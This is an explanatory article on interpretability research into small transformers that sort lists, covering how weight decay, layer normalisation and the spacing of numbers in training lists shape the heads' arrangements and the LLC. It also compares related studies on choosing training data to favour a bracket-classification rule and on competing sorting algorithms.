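Without layer normalisation, the early collapse in circuit rank left accuracy at about 20%, and the regular pattern behind the collapse began to break up only at around step 18,000. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals suspect that weight decay held the network in this pattern. The run with neither layer normalisation nor weight decay supports this, because it passed through a similar pattern at around step 45 and could sort a few hundred steps later. They could not explain why the network without layer normalisation never reached 100% accuracy.

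The network trained without weight decay reached the lowest loss in the study, but its tables were noisier than the baseline's, so cleaner tables don't always mean better performance.

### Lists with swapped neighbours

In another run, Urdshals and Urdshals added errors to the sorted half of the training lists. They swapped neighbouring numbers with a probability of 40% divided by the difference between them, so neighbours that differed by 1 changed places 40% of the time and those that differed by 4 changed places 10% of the time. Because every swap had less than a 50% chance of happening, sorting should still be the best strategy, but with less confidence.

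Circuit rank dropped after about 2,400 steps, but the LLC did not fall and the heads did not split the numbers. Their OV tables became near-opposites, as in copy-suppression, but their QK tables did not look like those in any other run. The authors treat this as a separate arrangement and do not understand the QK tables.

### Do networks simplify without being pushed?

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that neural networks have an inherent bias towards simpler solutions. Their best evidence is the run without weight decay, in which the LLC still fell substantially and the heads still partly split the numbers. Weight decay, an obvious explanation for the simplification, therefore can't be its only cause.

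According to the 2024 post, the Adam optimiser provides some regularisation even without weight decay. But removing weight decay still made the heads split the numbers less cleanly.

A more basic difficulty is that the loss was falling at the same time as the LLC. The network may have moved to vocabulary-splitting because that solution has a lower loss, and its lower complexity may have been incidental. To show a preference for simplicity itself, an experiment would need to compare solutions with the same loss and find that training favours the simpler one. Urdshals and Urdshals partly allow for this by describing a bias towards solutions that are simpler and can also give a lower loss on diverse data.

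The link between splitting and the fall in the LLC is also uncertain. The LLC fell whenever the heads split the numbers, but it also fell in the one-head network, where splitting is impossible. The 2024 post acknowledges that this doesn't fit well with its interpretation and that there is no conclusive evidence that specialisation causes the fall. The size of the fall also wasn't proportional to the amount of specialisation. Some of the fall may come from the tables becoming tidier in general, as they did when stripes appeared in the one-head network.

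Not every network simplifies after it has learned its task. The authors also trained a transformer to calculate running totals, another of McDougall's puzzles. Its LLC rose and levelled off as accuracy reached 100%, and the network went straight to its final structure.

These runs support the narrower claim that a sorting network trained without weight decay can become simpler, as measured by the LLC, after it has learned to sort. It is harder to judge how reliably this happens. Urdshals and Urdshals repeated the baseline with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. The number of ranges varied by at most one and their other results held, but they did not check systematically for the effect of the seed. Their argument depends most on training without weight decay, and they show only two such runs, one with layer normalisation and one without.

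## What decides how the heads divide the work?

In the small-gap run, the heads began to split the numbers and then moved to copy-suppression. This led Urdshals and Urdshals to suspect that the spacing of numbers in the training lists affects how the heads divide the work. To test this, they trained two-head networks on 35 datasets, including the baseline.

### Measuring and changing the gaps

If $l_i$ is the $i$-th number in a sorted list, the gap after it is $\delta_i = l_{i+1} - l_i$. For example, the list 3, 5, 8 has gaps of 2 and 3. The mean gap, $\bar\delta$, is the average of all gaps in all training lists, and the variance is the average squared distance of the gaps from that mean. Gaps of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 1, 5 and 9 both have a mean of 5, but their variances are 0.67 and 10.7.

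The baseline's mean gap is 52/11, or about 4.7. If we place markers at −1 and 51, just outside the range of possible numbers, ten random numbers divide the distance of 52 between the markers into 11 stretches with the same average length. The variance for random draws of this kind is $10 \cdot 52 \cdot 41 / (11^2 \cdot 12)$, or about 14.7.

Urdshals and Urdshals changed the gaps in four ways:

- They changed the length of the lists, from 3 numbers to 25. Longer lists pack the same range more tightly.
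- They raised the vocabulary from 52 tokens to 102 and 202, which spreads ten numbers over a wider range.
- They started from baseline lists and repeatedly removed those with the largest average gaps until the mean fell to a chosen value.
- They drew nine gaps uniformly from an allowed range, such as 2 to 8, and added them up to make a list. They discarded lists that didn't fit between 0 and 50 and shifted the others by a random amount.

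The first two methods can't separate the mean gap from the variance, because the list length and the vocabulary determine both when the numbers are random. Fixing the allowed gaps comes closest. Nine gaps must fit into a distance of 50, so their mean can't exceed about 5.6. As the largest allowed gap rises from 13 to 27, the mean stays near 5.2 while the variance grows.

### Which lists gave which arrangement

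Besides vocabulary-splitting and copy-suppression, the networks showed a third arrangement, one-head sorting, in which one head sorts the list and the entries in the other head's tables end up orders of magnitude smaller. Where random seeds gave different results, the table lists the most common one.

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed gaps from 2–6 to 2–11 | 4.0–5.1 | 2.0–6.8 | one-head sorting |
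| Allowed gaps from 2–12 to 2–19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | copy-suppression |
| Allowed gaps from 2–21 to 2–27 | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | vocabulary-splitting |
| Baseline lists without the widest | 2.0 | 1.6 | one-head sorting |
| Baseline lists without the widest | 2.2–2.4 | 2.2–2.7 | copy-suppression |
| Baseline lists without the widest | 2.7–3.3 | 3.9–6.3 | vocabulary-splitting |
| Random lists of 25 or 23 numbers | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.3 | one-head sorting |
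| Random lists of 22 down to 4 numbers | 2.3–10.7 | 2.6–65.2 | vocabulary-splitting |
| Random lists of 3 numbers | 13.3 | 93.5 | other |
| Random lists of 10, larger vocabulary | 9.4 and 18.3 | 63.9 and 265.8 | vocabulary-splitting |

The datasets with fixed allowed gaps are the best evidence that variance matters. With the mean gap near 5.2, the network sorts with one head at lower variances, uses copy-suppression at a variance of about 7.6, and uses vocabulary-splitting at about 10.8.

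The three arrangements also differ in how large the smaller head's weights are as a share of both heads' weights. Urdshals and Urdshals calculated this share after classifying each network by looking at its tables, so it played no part in the labels. The shares fell into a separate range for each arrangement, lowest in one-head sorting and highest in vocabulary-splitting.

The mean and variance alone don't determine the outcome. At a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 to 2.3, lists of 10 numbers lead to copy-suppression and lists of 23 lead to one-head sorting. The longer lists also span more of the range, about 48 on average, which is almost all of it, compared with about 20 for the shorter lists. Either length or span could matter, and the experiments don't separate them.

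The arrangement also doesn't change at a single variance. A variance of 3.9 gives vocabulary-splitting at a mean of 2.7 and one-head sorting at a mean of 4.8. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean, to measure spread relative to the typical gap, doesn't separate the arrangements either, because the result is about 0.40 for both the one-head network with a mean of 2.0 and the splitting networks with a mean of 5.2. With random lists, the arrangement also changes directly from one-head sorting at 23 numbers to vocabulary-splitting at 22, without copy-suppression in between.

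### Why the weaker head shrinks

Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the three arrangements to weight decay. When the gaps vary a lot, the network benefits from two heads and keeps both. When the gaps vary less, a second head helps less, and weight decay shrinks its weights. A head with much smaller weights than the other can't dominate any range of numbers, so it stops handling its own ranges and makes small adjustments across all ranges instead, which is copy-suppression. When the gaps vary even less, these adjustments help too little, and weight decay nearly switches the head off.

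The explanation fits the sizes of the heads, but Urdshals and Urdshals did not test it directly. They expect the thresholds to depend on the strength of weight decay, which they did not vary. Their runs without weight decay used baseline lists, on which both heads stay active anyway. A more direct test would be to train without weight decay on lists with gaps of 2 to 8. If the second head still shrank, something other than weight decay would have to be responsible.

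A network's earlier training also matters. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline network further on small-gap lists, it switched from vocabulary-splitting to copy-suppression. The copy-suppressing network kept using copy-suppression when they trained it further on baseline lists. Training on baseline lists can therefore end with either arrangement, depending on the network's starting point.

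They give two possible reasons. First, the copy-suppressing network has a lower LLC, although the LLC estimates for the two runs used different sampler settings. Second, one head's ranges can shrink gradually until the other head covers everything, but they see no such smooth path back.

### Why smaller gaps produce narrower ranges

In networks that split the numbers into ranges, the gaps also affect the number of ranges. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that networks with a vocabulary of 202 had as many ranges as the baseline, but wider ones, while networks sorting lists of 20 numbers had more ranges. The full paper relates this to how quickly attention falls off from one number to the next.

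If a list contains 10, 12 and 15, and 10 is the current token, the correct output is 12. If one head's OV table copies 12 and 15 equally strongly, only their attention scores, which are in row 10 of the QK table, can separate them. If the scores fall in a straight line, those for 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope.

If the slope were 1 per number, for example, the scores of 12 and 15 would differ by 3, and softmax would give 12 about 95% of the attention the two numbers share. If the list contained 13 instead of 15, the scores would differ by only 1, and 12 would get about 73%. Raising that to 95% would take a slope of 3. Lists with smaller gaps between numbers therefore need steeper slopes.

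A steeper slope covers fewer numbers before it uses up the available range of scores. If scores can fall by 12, a slope of 1 can cover 12 numbers but a slope of 3 only 4. Each head needs a slope only across the numbers it copies, so dividing the vocabulary into narrower ranges allows steeper slopes without larger weights.

To measure the slope, Urdshals and Urdshals marked the parts of each QK table above the diagonal where the head copies the attended number. They divided these parts into regions according to the ranges that the current and attended numbers belong to. For a region $\mathcal{R}$ that runs from column $j$ to column $k$, the QK gradient is

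$$\nabla^{\mathcal{R}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{rows}}}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k-j},$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the score in row $i$ and column $j$, and $N_{\text{rows}}$ is the number of rows in the region. The gradient is the average drop in score per number. For the whole network, they weighted each region by how often the training lists use it and divided by the average size of the QK weights.

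In the baseline, about 99% of the counted predictions fall in the five regions next to the diagonal, where average losses are between 0.02 and 0.04. The rest involve large gaps and fall in three regions further away, where losses are between 0.30 and 0.62. In one of these three regions, the scores rise with distance instead of falling. The network has learned the right slope only where the training lists often require it, which fits McDougall's finding that large jumps can cause sorting errors.

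If the account is right, the gradient multiplied by the mean gap should stay roughly constant. Urdshals and Urdshals fitted a line to this product across their datasets:

$$\bar\delta \cdot \hat\nabla_{\text{QK}} = 0.004\,\bar\delta + 0.468.$$

The line puts the product at 0.48 for a mean gap of 2.3 and 0.54 for a mean gap of 18.3, the smallest and largest mean gaps that led to vocabulary-splitting. The product rises by about 13% while the mean gap grows eightfold. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals take this to mean that a network narrows its ranges until it separates typical neighbours well enough, after which steeper slopes would hardly reduce the loss.

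The datasets with larger vocabularies are a weak test of this idea. If the vocabulary is four times larger, a stretched copy of the baseline's solution would have a quarter of the slope and four times the mean gap, so the product of the two would be the same whatever had determined the baseline's ranges. Changing the list length is a better test because it changes how densely the numbers fill a fixed range.

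The argument also simplifies the network considerably by treating every gap as equal to the mean, every row as a straight line and every row in a region as equally common. It assumes that the QK table does all the sorting, although McDougall found that the OV table corrects mistakes between close numbers, where the slope matters most. Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the gradients of a trained network to see whether it became better at sorting different gaps, so the evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

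### Choosing data to get a particular algorithm

Urdshals and Urdshals changed the training lists and observed which arrangement followed. Wang and Murfet instead chose a solution and then looked for training data that would favour it. Their transformers classified strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not, a task they took from Li and colleagues.

Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The Nested rule accepts a string only if every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The training data leave out the strings on which the rules disagree, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. On those strings, a network that has learned Nested has an accuracy near 1, while one that has learned Equal-Count has an accuracy near 0.

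When losses are equal, free energy favours the solution with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet estimated how upweighting each of 1,024 training examples would change each solution's LLC. Among the examples that would raise one LLC much more than the other, they found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. Both rules reject all of these strings, so both stay perfectly accurate on the training data when more of them are added.

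They generated more strings of each type, replaced some of the original incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean accuracy on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | falls for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

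When the dataset contained more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. They designed the other dataset to make Equal-Count more complex. It also moved the results in the intended direction, but by making Nested simpler instead. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may be unreliable for changes this large.

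Wang and Murfet show more control over the outcome than the sorting study does, since they used measurements to select the examples before retraining. Their results don't prove that the LLC caused the change, because new training strings also alter every weight update from the start, which could favour one rule regardless of its complexity. Their networks also had several layers, and the networks' two rules give different answers on unseen strings, whereas the sorting network's arrangements carry out much the same procedure in different ways.

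### Different algorithms from the same data

The initial weights can also have an influence. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort random lists without repeats, usually of 16 numbers. Each layer had one attention head and an MLP. They kept the order of the training data fixed and varied only the initial weights.

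All the networks sorted perfectly at the training length, but they fell into two groups. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in single-stage networks but reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to about zero in two-stage networks. With equal initial scales for both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All networks became two-stage when the second layer's initial scale was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012.

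Unlike the single-stage networks, the two-stage networks also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues trace much of this difference to the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted list. With numbers from 1 to 256, the mean gap in a list of 16 is 257/17, or about 15, while a list of all 256 numbers has only gaps of 1. In many two-stage networks, the first layer can handle gaps of 1 by itself, and the second takes over as gaps grow. Single-stage networks make mistakes on runs of consecutive numbers. After training on lists of 32, they scored 0.89 on fully consecutive lists, compared with 1.00 for two-stage networks.

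Training on longer lists made single-stage networks better at small gaps, and at a training length of 64 they too scored 1.00 on fully consecutive lists. But longer training lists also reduced the largest gap that either type of network could handle. These results support Urdshals and Urdshals' view that the gaps in the training data shape what a network can do, and they come from an architecture the pair did not study.

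### Are simpler solutions more general?

Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that neural networks are biased towards "simpler and more general solutions". Their results give little support to the "more general" part. In the baseline and small-gap runs, the LLC fell, but neither network got better at sorting the other's lists. The network trained without weight decay had noisier tables than the baseline but a lower loss, both on its own lists and on small-gap lists.

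The networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained to sort are a clearer counterexample, since those that used fewer layers generalised worse. The pattern reversed when the researchers trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list. Single-stage networks did better on longer lists, because two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer. A solution's simplicity therefore doesn't determine how well it generalises, which depends on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common as lists get longer.

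However, "simpler" means different things in the two studies. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the attention layers a network needs and did not measure the LLC, so a two-stage network could in principle have the lower LLC.

Their results also depend on the number of heads. One-layer networks with two heads, the closest match to the Urdshals' baseline, sorted longer lists well, while those with one head did not. The failure on longer lists is therefore more relevant to one-head sorting than to vocabulary-splitting. In a separate test of 20 two-head networks, removing either head eliminated most of the accuracy. This agrees with the sorting study's finding that random lists with widely varying gaps usually keep both heads in use.
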